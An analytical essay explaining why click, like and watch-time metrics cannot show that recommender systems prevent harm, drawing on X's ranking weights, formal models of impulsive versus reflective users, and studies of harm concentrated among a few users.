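# Why behavioural engagement metrics are insufficient for measuring harm prevention in recommender systems

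## What do engagement metrics record, and what would count as preventing harm?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as social media posts, streaming videos, news headlines or products. The companies that run these systems tune and judge them mostly by engagement, meaning the actions users take on items, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. Engagement carries some information about what people value, but whether it can also show that a system prevents harm is disputed.

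The earliest recommender systems, in the mid-1990s, relied on users' stated opinions. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the discussion network Usenet, asked readers to rate each post with a single keystroke, and Netflix later asked for star ratings. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems, it proved hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers used records of their behaviour as a substitute. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on a reader's click history.

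### How a feed is ranked

Ranking usually takes two steps. A machine-learning model estimates, for one user and one item, how likely each of several actions is. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and puts the items with the highest totals at the top:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is its weight. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking algorithms typically have a sum like this at their core, often with hundreds of other terms and adjustments. The paper came out of a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

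X, formerly Twitter, publishes its own version and describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code that X released in August 2026, reports about sixty predictions per post. Social Media Today, a trade publication, listed some of the weights that month: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Predicted rejections lower the score, with weights of −31 for a block, −43 for a tap on "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

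Suppose two posts compete for the top of a feed and only three actions matter. The weights below are X's from August, but the probabilities are invented.

| Post | Like (weight 0.5) | Reply (weight 5) | "Not interested" (weight −43) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape photo from an account the user follows | 20% → 0.100 | 1% → 0.050 | 0.1% → −0.043 | 0.107 |
| Political jibe from a stranger | 4% → 0.020 | 6% → 0.300 | 0.3% → −0.129 | 0.191 |

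X ranks the jibe above the photo. This user is a fifth as likely to like the jibe and three times as likely to reject it, but the chance of a reply outweighs both. The jibe's score is still higher, at 0.143, after the 25% discount that X applies to posts from accounts the user does not follow. If X changed the weight on "not interested" from −43 to −90, the photo would rank first without any change in users' behaviour. That weight had moved to −55.72 by early December 2026, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a user named Mick.

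The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take an action, such as reporting or liking the post. It does not count the reports or likes the post has already received. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that the prediction needs a large weight to make any difference.

The sum has no term for how the user felt an hour later, or for anyone who never saw the post. The actions it counts can also be hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone liking a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, which could be for the awards, the artist or the dress. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places actions on a spectrum from impulsive to deliberative. The formula Twitter released in 2023 appeared to ignore how long a user was likely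 to pause on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the omission, arguing that people cannot help staring at trash they would never share. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so about two minutes of predicted viewing add as much to the sum as a like predicted with certainty.

Contributors to Lawfare with two decades of experience in and around large platforms argue that recommender systems are too complex to be described as pursuing only engagement, and that a company that wants to last has to care about the health of its platform. X's formula supports their point, since it subtracts heavily for predicted rejection. But the case against using engagement to measure harm prevention does not depend on platforms pursuing engagement alone.

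### Six classes of metric, four levels of objective

Cunningham and colleagues sort the numbers that platforms use into six classes.

| Class | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A user's active choice to use the service | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
| Engagement | An action by a user on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality | A score for an item, the same for every viewer, with a clearly good or bad direction | Toxicity, spam or informativeness score |
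| Item-level survey | An answer about one item | Whether a post was worth the user's time |
| User-level survey | An answer about the user's overall experience or attitudes | Satisfaction with the service, bullying in the past week |
| User control | A setting that affects what the user will see | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

A like counts as engagement because it is a social act that other people can see. Tapping "not interested" and filing a report are both controls, so X's formula mixes two of the classes. A journal version of the paper, *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*, appeared in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences* in 2025, according to Rankless' *Smitha Milli*, a profile of one of its authors.

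The workshop paper also separates four levels at which a company can pursue a metric. A topline objective is a goal for a team or the whole company, such as daily users, revenue or the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A holdback objective measures the effect of a team's changes, typically over six to twelve months, by comparing users who received them with a randomly chosen group who did not (the holdout). A launch objective is a criterion for whether a single change goes live, usually after a test of one or two weeks. A value function objective is a term in the ranking formula, such as the predicted probability of a click. "The platform maximises engagement" can be true at one level and false at another. For example, a company might rank by predicted clicks and still refuse to launch a change that increases rule-breaking content.

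Companies can use an engagement metric as a ranking target, as in X's formula, or as a test for whether to launch a change. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that teams inside these companies often have targets for short-run engagement. People can also offer the metric as evidence of safety, arguing that the system must be treating users well because they keep clicking and few complain. This discussion concerns only that last use.

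A metric that works for one of these jobs won't necessarily work for another. Pinterest's engineers regard long-term holdouts as the ground truth about the value of showing users fresh content, but the results come slowly. In *PinEqualizer* (2026) they therefore use a quicker proxy, the amount of new content that receives a set number of positive engagements within a set number of days. This may be a sensible way to measure whether new content becomes popular, but treating it as evidence that the content is harmless would require a separate argument.

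### Harm, and the comparison that prevention requires

A recommender system can harm its own user. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) consider a person with an eating disorder who wants to see dieting videos. They ask whether it is reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart that wish if research shows that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with the disorder. The person's clicks on these videos would reflect a sincere wish to watch them.

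Harm can also fall on people other than the user. Suppose a teenager shares a clip that humiliates a classmate, and hundreds of strangers laugh and pass it on. The platform records the strangers' engagement, but the person harmed is the classmate, who may not even have an account. Harm to society is spread more widely. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified posts hostile to an opposing group, compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first. If such posts make groups more hostile to one another, everyone is harmed. The audit measured the amplification, but not whether it increased hostility between groups.

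Preventing harm means reducing it compared with what would have happened under a different system or without a safeguard. If H₁ is the harm that occurs with a safeguard in place, and H₀ is the harm the same people would have suffered over the same period without it, then the harm prevented is H₀ − H₁. Nobody can observe both quantities for the same person, and a single total measures at most one of them. If 5% of a service's users report being bullied in a given month, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the safeguard brought it down from 8% or a change to the ranking pushed it up from 3%.

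A holdout group, which does not receive a product change, provides an estimate of what would have happened without it. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Instagram compared users who had received recent product changes with a group that had not. The changes had reduced the severity of bullying but not the share of users who reported it. Where no holdout exists, the engineering standard IEEE 7010 recommends measuring well-being before and after a change, in both users and a control group of non-users, and comparing the differences. If users' average score falls from 7.0 to 6.8 while non-users' falls from 7.0 to 6.5, the estimated effect of the change is +0.3, even though users feel worse than before. This estimate assumes that the two groups' scores would otherwise have moved by the same amount, which is a much safer assumption when people are randomly assigned to the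 groups.

Whether a ranking system appears to prevent harm can depend on what it is compared with. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, replacing the ordinary feed with one ordered mainly by time raised the share of views going to untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary feeds combined engagement-based ranking with terms that pushed low-quality content down, so the results don't show whether ranking by engagement alone would also have kept that share lower than ordering by time.

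### Whether the number measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Early news recommenders used clicks on headlines as the measure of value to the user. Clicks indicate interest, but Partnership on AI describes clickbait as lying entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks. Formal models of engagement and welfare describe how such a gap can open, but its size in practice varies from case to case and has to be measured.

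Two studies of health videos found different relationships between likes and quality. *The theoretical impact of AI-based quality evaluation of short-video health information* covered videos about a lung cancer treatment on three Chinese platforms, including Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Likes had almost no correlation with quality scores (r = 0.062) and accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in them. *The quality and reliability of short videos about depression on TikTok (Douyin)* reports positive correlations between likes and quality of 0.25 to 0.36, depending on the rating scale. The depression study alone might suggest that likes are a weak but usable guide to quality, but the cancer study does not support that conclusion. Neither study measured whether viewers came to harm.

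The term "engagement" also has a validity problem. In *What is User Engagement?*, Jansen, Guan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 241 research articles and found the definitions so inconsistent that they recommend using the term as a label for a category rather than the name of a single thing.

Under Goodhart's law, even a valid measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Replies on X, for example, are a fair sign of conversation as long as nobody gains from collecting them. Once predicted replies increase a post's reach, people have a reason to write posts designed to attract replies. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that appear to push people to reply, share or click. According to the company's description of the reply label, the ranking does not count predicted replies to such posts, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that the rule was live. The problem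 is especially serious for evidence of safety, because a company that offers engagement as proof of users' welfare is relying on a number it has spent years increasing.

### Well-being is not one quantity

Docherty and Biega (2022) argue in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* that well-being has no single meaning, which complicates any attempt to measure it directly and rank content by it instead of by engagement. Eudaimonic accounts define well-being as living well and developing one's capacities. Hedonistic accounts define it as pleasant feeling and the absence of pain, which researchers usually measure by asking people about their mood and satisfaction with life. Structural accounts tie it to circumstances such as income, housing and access to health care. Each leads to different measurements, and there is little agreement even within one family of accounts. A review that Docherty and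 Biega cite found 45 versions of eudaimonic well-being and 63 ways of measuring them.

They test engagement against a more clinical target, an eight-question test for internet addiction that requires five positive answers for a diagnosis. They argue that only two of the eight criteria would leave a visible pattern in engagement data: needing ever more time online to feel satisfied, and repeatedly trying and failing to cut down. Engagement data would not show whether a user lies to relatives about their use or puts a job at risk. Even detecting both visible criteria perfectly could therefore never meet the threshold of five. This argument rests on the wording of the questions, not on usage logs, and researchers still dispute whether internet addiction is a disorder. Engagement data are ambiguous however that dispute is resolved. A user who disappears for two weeks and then returns for long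 sessions may have relapsed after trying to quit, or may have been travelling without a reliable connection.

The objection also applies to survey scales and clinical scores, because they too rest on a view of what a good life is. Docherty and Biega ask designers to state that view openly so that users can contest it. They add that a platform could not tell good engagement from bad without also modelling each user's intentions and background. They do not endorse the intrusive data collection this might require, and suggest reducing particular harms and involving users in design instead.

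Stray and colleagues argue against focusing on harms alone, because a ranking system needs an objective and a list of things to avoid does not supply one. That seems right for building a recommender system, but checking a safeguard requires less. Evaluators can test whether it reduced unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers without first defining what it means for a teenager to flourish. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that it could reduce such contact, while general well-being was hard to shift. A narrow measure still depends on a judgement about what counts as harm and to whom, so evaluators have to state that judgement and the alternative they use for comparison. The measure also does not show whether some other harm grew in the meantime.

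## Why can engagement rise while users are worse off?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. The platform can still make them worse off because it relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people do shows what they want. The model thus sets aside the common explanation that companies earn money from the time people spend and care little about what it does to them.

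Their everyday example is a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host sees this and refills the bowl, but can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips and wants more or was hoping that someone would move them out of reach.

### Two selves and one session length

The model splits a user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the authors count its preferences as the user's actual ones. Items such as posts or videos arrive one after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

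- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The authors call this the content's "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.

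A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 still wants content. This phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, so further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That adds p/(1−p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the two phases together gives:

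expected length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The net value also equals v/(1−q) minus W times the length, because the user gains value only in the first phase but gives up time in both. System 2 decides whether to open the app, and the user stays away if the expected net value is negative.

Let v = 2 and W = 1. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content.

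| Content | p | q | Expected length | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 items | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 items | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.95 | 0.9 | 29 items, if the user came | −9, so the user quits |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 items | 19 |

Suppose the platform tests a change and sessions grow from 11 items to about 20. The user is now twice as well off if the change raised q, but has lost nearly all the benefit if it raised p. The platform sees only session length, so the test looks like a success in both cases.

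Engagement also doesn't fall before the user leaves. As p rises, sessions lengthen until p reaches 10/11, where they last 20 items and have no net value to the user. Beyond that point the user stops coming and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the value of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. In practice people have different things to do with their time, so they would leave at different points, and a fall in the number of users could reveal the problem, though this doesn't settle whether retention is a good enough check.

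The harm in this model is limited, however, because System 2 forecasts the whole session correctly on average. Moreish content can cancel the benefit of a visit, but nobody keeps visiting a service that leaves them worse off than staying away. The losses are larger without an accurate forecast. Someone who believed that p was 0.5 when it was really 0.95 would expect to gain 9 but lose 9 on average, for as long as the mistake lasted. The model also leaves out addiction in the full sense, where past consumption changes how much a person gets from consuming or abstaining later.

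### When engagement is still a fair guide

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that whether engagement misleads depends on the "content manifold", the set of combinations of p, q and v that the available content can produce. A platform can't set these numbers directly. It can only change something it observes, such as the topic of the videos, which shifts p, q and v together in ways it can't observe. Some content is like salad, where people who eat more are generally better off, and some is like potato chips, where eating more can leave them worse off.

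Moreish content can also be good for people, in which case raising engagement can help users up to a point. Suppose that items which appeal more to impulse are also more valuable on reflection, so that v = 2 + p, with q = 0.9 and W = 1 as before. At p = 0, a session lasts 10 items and is worth 10. The value peaks at about p = 0.68, where sessions last 12 items and are worth 14.7. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but their value falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.95, where they last more than 29 items.

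The paper also proves that the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for the user in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen even if the user has no self-control problem. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, so the user stays longer because they need more time to get what they came for. With p = 0, ten items worth 2 each give a net value of 10, while twenty items worth 1.3 each give only 6.

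Engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable per item. The paper bounds how much users can lose in that case. If moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1, value per item (v) always stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best content for the user produces sessions of about 10 items, then the user loses at most about 1.2 out of a value of roughly 10 when the platform maximises engagement. This supports using engagement metrics under those conditions, but a platform can't work out p or v from session length. It would need other evidence to know whether it could trust its engagement data.

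Some of that evidence could be behavioural. If many users leave as soon as a reminder to take a break interrupts their feed, that suggests they were staying on impulse. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, watching gossip probably creates a stronger urge to watch more. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, suggest comparing quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. Where the two differ, the platform has reason to doubt that the clicks reflect what users want. Behaviour can therefore reveal a self-control problem, but these inferences depend on a theory of how a break or a click affects people. The slower actions can also be partly impulsive, so they don't give an unbiased measure of what people want.

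A platform also can't correct the problem just by assuming that engagement overstates value and aiming for a little less of it. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a service that suggests several videos at once. More suggestions give system 2 a better choice, but they also raise the chance that one of them catches system 1. Maximising engagement usually leads to too many suggestions, but in one case they construct, it leads to too few. There, more options make the user pickier, for fear of getting sucked in, so the user watches less but gets more out of it.

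### Users who know what they want

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that a large gap between engagement and user welfare can open even if users have no inner conflict. The users in its model always choose the best option they are shown, but the platform never shows them some options that would serve them better.

On each visit, the platform shows two items, and the user takes one or neither. In the paper's main figures, popular items have an average value of 1 to everybody. Niche items have an average value of −1 to most people but a very high value to a small fraction f of users. That high value is (1−f)/f, so niche items are worth zero on average across all users. If 1% of users love niche items, those users value them at 99. Engagement measures how often a user takes an item, and utility measures how much the user's choices are worth to them. Later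 visits count for less in both totals.

If the fraction f of users who love niche items is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement shows two popular items on every visit, so it never identifies the users who would have loved something else. Under the paper's formulas, a user offered two popular items takes one on about 84% of visits. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, the figure for most users falls to 76%. The few users who love niche items already take a popular one 84% of the time, so serving them better can add at most 16 percentage points. The metric counts every choice equally, whether it was worth 1 or 99 to the user.

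Another policy begins by showing one item of each type and goes back to popular items once a user's choices suggest no special taste for niche ones. If a platform gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, switching to this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. If the platform counts only the present visit, switching lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%.

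The 53.4% is an average over all users in a limiting case, where users who love niche items become vanishingly rare and their enthusiasm grows without bound. It comes from giving enormous gains to this tiny minority while everyone else loses slightly, and it is not an estimate for any real service. Simulations with less extreme tastes and a platform that knew nothing about users in advance still showed a gap when a liking for niche items was rare enough. The loss in the model consists of good things that users never found, not injuries.

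The result still matters for measurement, because a test that compared the two policies on engagement would narrowly favour the one that is much worse for users. The better policy never measures utility, and learns who likes niche items entirely from users' choices. Those choices are evidence of people's tastes once the platform has offered them something new, but the total number of choices is a poor measure of how well the platform has served them.

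### When recommendations change what people want

Both of these models assume that tastes stay the same. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Three of its six authors worked at Meta. In the paper's model, the recommender never suggests anything harmful. The user either accepts a recommendation or looks elsewhere, and harmful items exist only elsewhere, like fake-news sites that a platform never recommends but people can still find.

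If tastes are fixed, the model strongly supports engagement. The chance that the user picks something harmful is:

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × (harmful items' share of the user's choices elsewhere)

With fixed tastes, the platform can't alter that share, so it can reduce harm only by getting more clicks, because people watching harmless videos aren't looking for harmful ones. The paper proves that maximising clicks also minimises harm, and that adding an explicit penalty for harm to the objective doesn't change what the platform should recommend.

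The result fails once people's tastes move towards what they consume. In the main simulations, a user's next taste is 15% their inherent taste, 50% the harmless item they have just chosen and 35% their current taste. For example, a viewer's inherent and current taste might both be 2 on a scale of film violence from 0 to 10. After a film at level 6, the viewer's taste moves to 4.0. After another it reaches 4.7, and if the films stay at level 6 it settles at about 5.1. None of these films counts as harmful, but the viewer now finds harmful films at level 9 more attractive than before. A platform that picks whatever people are most likely to click may therefore be making them more likely to seek out harmful material later.

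One obvious remedy is to keep updating the user's profile and choose the most clickable items each time. Chee and colleagues prove that this can fall short of the best policy by any amount, if harm carries a heavy enough penalty. They then simulated the process with tastes estimated from real film ratings, and counted a film as harmful if the IMDb parental guide rated it "severe" for something such as violence or nudity. For action films, the results were:

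| Policy | Chance of a click | Chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| Most clicks, assuming tastes never change | 77.8% | 7.1% |
| Takes changing tastes into account | 81.0% | 5.5% |

This is weaker evidence against engagement metrics than the theory might suggest, because the policy with the most clicks in the long run also had the least harm. On these averages, harmful films made up about 32% of the choices users made elsewhere under the policy that assumed fixed tastes and 29% under the one that allowed for change. So most of the improvement came from users going elsewhere less often, and a smaller part from steering their tastes. The size of the gap also varied, and for fantasy films, updating the profile and maximising clicks did about as well as the more careful method.

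The simulation therefore shows that a platform can miss avoidable harm by maximising clicks as if tastes were fixed, not that high engagement goes with harm. The favourable link between clicks and safety also depends on assuming that the platform filters out everything harmful. If some harmful items get through, clicks on them count as engagement too.

### Functional misalignment

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, defines "functional misalignment" as a mismatch between an algorithm's skill at predicting behaviour and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so systems trained on behaviour learn them best. What the system shows people affects what they do next, and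 their behaviour becomes new training data. Across millions of users, small biases can grow into large social effects, such as hostility between political groups.

Feedback can distort a measure of quality even without personalised recommendations. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman cites, people listened to songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but the winners differed between groups that started under identical conditions. A song's quality, as measured in a control group, poorly predicted its popularity. The download counts recorded people's choices accurately, but those choices depended heavily on which songs others had happened to download first.

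Lerman argues that more data or better predictions won't solve this problem, and the two-systems model supports that argument. A platform that could predict session length perfectly would still not know whether a session of about 20 items was worth 1 to the user or 19. Lerman adds that openness doesn't solve the problem either, because people who understand how a feed exploits their reactions still have those reactions.

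But Lerman's paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, and its claim is stronger than the formal models support. Lerman describes behaviour as a systematically biased guide to what people want, whereas Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan find that the bias depends on the content. Platforms can also give less weight to quick reactions, as X does with likes. Lerman traces political polarisation and distress among teenagers to the same mechanism, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the distress. The argument plausibly explains how such harms could arise, but experiments are needed to establish whether they do.

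### Which self should count?

The two-systems model and Lerman's argument both depend on the assumption that the reflective self is the right judge of a person's welfare. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) states this standard more fully by contrasting revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Of these conditions, only self-control concerns impulse. The users in the model by Besbes and colleagues have perfect self-control but lack a richer set of options.

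Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, draws on Harry Frankfurt's philosophy to argue for siding with the reflective self. Frankfurt pointed out that people have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. On Frankfurt's view, a person's will is their own when they act on the desires they endorse. Brown concludes that giving in to bad habits, even all the time, is a way of failing to be oneself, and that recommender systems frustrate users' second-order desires by relying on behaviour. Some evidence also suggests that quick behaviour departs from people's considered views. *The Inversion Problem* describes an audit of Facebook which found that News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users said they valued those posts equally.

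Still, the reflective self isn't always the better judge. *The Inversion Problem* accepts that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, especially in predictable settings where people are well practised. Reflective desires can also be less settled than they seem. Brown imagines a lawyer who realises she would rather paint, but only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in law. The question partly creates the desire it uncovers, and a platform's questions to its users might do the same. Some people may also say they want more documentaries because they feel they ought to, and then enjoy their evenings less when they get them. And if what people watch changes their tastes, it isn't clear whether their earlier or later preferences should count.

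In the first example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the number of unwanted items per session from 1 to 9. If each of these items gives some momentary pleasure that ought to count, worth x, then the shorter session is worth 9 + x and the longer one 1 + 9x. The longer session is better only if x is greater than 1, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. So counting the impulsive self's pleasure doesn't solve the problem, because the platform would need to know x and W to tell whether the longer session was better, and it cannot infer either from session length.

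The dispute matters more when a platform acts on its view of what users really want. A critic can fairly call this paternalism, since somebody at the company is deciding that what users chose isn't what they wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues don't use that word, but their model offers a reply, because it measures welfare by users' own long-run preferences rather than by the platform's opinion of what is good for them. They also say that removing all moreish content wouldn't be best for users, and that some of it makes people better off. One of the measures they discuss is a break reminder that users choose to add to their own feeds.

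*The Inversion Problem* gives the example of a "smart pantry" that restocks itself by tracking what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has compromised by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos are disappearing and orders more, in bigger bags. By following the owner's behaviour, it overrides a decision the owner had already thought through. Following people's clicks is therefore not neutral, because it favours their impulses over their considered decisions.

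I don't think this reply completely answers the objection. The same paper concedes that a recommender may sometimes have to override what users appear to want, and that nobody can ever measure true preferences. A company that acts on its best guess about what users would want on reflection could easily guess in its own favour.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that systems learn what people want their own preferences to be. They oppose a blanket rule against changing users' tastes because people often consent to the change, for example when they ask a music service to get them into jazz. Brown would have platforms explain their recommendations and give users more control over them. Both proposals leave more of the decision to the user and require the platform to learn what clicks and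 viewing time don't record.

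## Which harms does engagement data miss altogether?

The models of divided selves and changing tastes concern behaviour that a platform records but may misinterpret. Some harms are never recorded, because they happen after the user has closed the app or to somebody who wasn't using it. Others do change recorded behaviour, but in so few people that the change is too small to notice in an average.

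### Harm after the session

In the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then checked by hand what the app had shown them over three months. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, 223 of them often felt bad. Body-focused posts that the researchers classed as "eating disorder adjacent" made up 10.5% of what those teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% of what the other teenagers saw.

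This doesn't show that the posts caused the feelings. Teenagers who already disliked their bodies may have lingered on such posts and so received more of them. If so, the ranking system was treating a sign of distress as a sign of interest, and only the survey could reveal the mistake.

Time spent on social media is also a poor guide to who is harmed. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, a study of early adolescents, found that strong emotional reactions to comparisons with people who seem better off predicted rising depressive symptoms, but the amount of social media use did not. Two teenagers with identical viewing histories could therefore face different risks.

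Some offline harms even count as success in engagement data. Smithsonian magazine's *Australia’s Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* (2026) describes concern that endless scrolling displaces sleep, and a platform would record that lost sleep as extra late-night viewing. The same article mentions Kristin Bride, a campaigner whose son died by suicide after people bullied him online. In engagement data, an account that becomes inactive after a tragedy looks the same as one whose owner lost interest.

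### Harm to people who aren't watching

Some of the most serious alleged harms of social media fall on people other than the viewer. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that estimate the effects of social media using outside causes of variation in internet access or social media use. Some of these found that social media increases hate crimes. The attackers' hours online would still count as engagement. However, these studies estimate the effect of social media as a whole, so they don't show how much of it comes from ranking.

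The attention that children's own posts attract can also harm them. Arturo Bejar, a former senior engineering and product leader at Meta, told TIME that Instagram's algorithm rewards suggestive content even from children who don't know what they are doing.

A service can even harm people who don't use it. Where most teenagers use social media, those who don't may feel left out, which the statistician Tobias Dahl and colleagues call the "cost of missing out". According to Smithsonian magazine, this effect could mask the true impact of social media in existing studies. It would also undermine the comparison between users and non-users that IEEE 7010 recommends, because the estimated harm would be zero if a service made both groups equally worse off.

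### Harm concentrated in a small group

A small share of users accounts for most of the exposure to some kinds of harmful content. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Nature*, reports that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election. The average person in that 1% therefore saw about 400 times as many such links as the average person outside it. On YouTube in the second half of 2020, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels.

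Budak and colleagues mainly argue that public debate exaggerates the problem of harmful content, because the typical user sees very little of it. People who see a lot of it have often gone looking for it, and only 0.4% of YouTube's algorithmic recommendations led to extremist channels. A different ranking might therefore have prevented less exposure than the totals suggest. But people who seek out extremist videos are also keen users of the service, so their engagement doesn't reveal a problem. Budak and colleagues want platforms to report exposure among the heaviest consumers of harmful content, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest.

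Engagement data can also make harm look more common than it is. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Facebook links in which fake-news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Estimating what people read from the heavily shared links would have overstated the share of fake news almost threefold.

The evidence on adolescents is less settled. An earlier study by Beyens and colleagues found that social media use had a negative effect on well-being for 28% of adolescents, a positive one for 26% and a negligible one for nearly half. *Changing or stable?* compared two rounds of repeated surveys and found that the largest subgroup (40%) had stable effects that were small or not statistically significant. But *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025) followed 479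 Dutch adolescents for 100 days and found a negative effect on well-being for 64.3%, none for 24.4% and a positive one for 11.3%.

The study counted any standardised effect below −0.05 as negative, so the 64.3% is not the share of teenagers who suffered serious harm. The average effect was −0.08. On a day when a teenager's use was one standard deviation above their own norm, their happiness was one to two points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. The teenagers reported their mood and their use on the same evening, so a bad day may sometimes have led to more scrolling. Most effects in these studies are small, whether positive or negative, but a few teenagers could still be severely harmed. In 2024, the US National Academies similarly documented harm to individual teenagers but found too little evidence that social media was damaging adolescent health across the population.

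A platform also cannot assume that the same people will always be at risk. *Changing or stable?* found a correlation of only 0.11 between how strongly social media affected a teenager's well-being in the first round of the study and in the second.

### How an average hides serious harm

Suppose a company tests a new ranking system on one million users and keeps another million on the old one. During the test, 1,000 people in the old group suffer serious harm, compared with 1,500 in the new group. The extra 500 people would otherwise have used the service an average amount, but each now halves their use.

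Mean use in the new group falls by 500 ÷ 1,000,000 × 50%, or 0.025%. To tell whether the drop is more than chance, the company compares it with the standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary if it repeated the test. If the standard deviation of use equals its mean, the standard error is 0.1% for each group and about 0.14% for the difference between them. Analysts usually look for a difference of at least two standard errors, and this drop is less than a fifth of a standard error.

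| What the company measures | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean use (old ranking = 100) | 100 | 99.975 | −0.025 | 0.14 |
| Complete count of harmed users | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 50 |
| Harmed users expected in a survey of 10,000 per group | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Among the Dutch adolescents, the standard deviation of daily use was 78% of the mean, and using that figure would reduce the standard error only to 0.11%. If all 500 people quit, mean use would fall by only 0.05%. For an 80% chance of detecting the original 0.025% fall, the company would need about 250 million users in each group. It could reduce the noise by adjusting for how much each person used the service before the test, but past use would have to explain about 99.6% of the variation for a million users per group to be enough.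 Even if the company detected a 0.025% fall, the cause could be that a million people were very slightly bored. And if the harmed users scrolled more, the metric would improve.

A complete count would be enough to detect the difference of 500, which is ten standard errors. But no company has a complete count, and few users report what happens to them.

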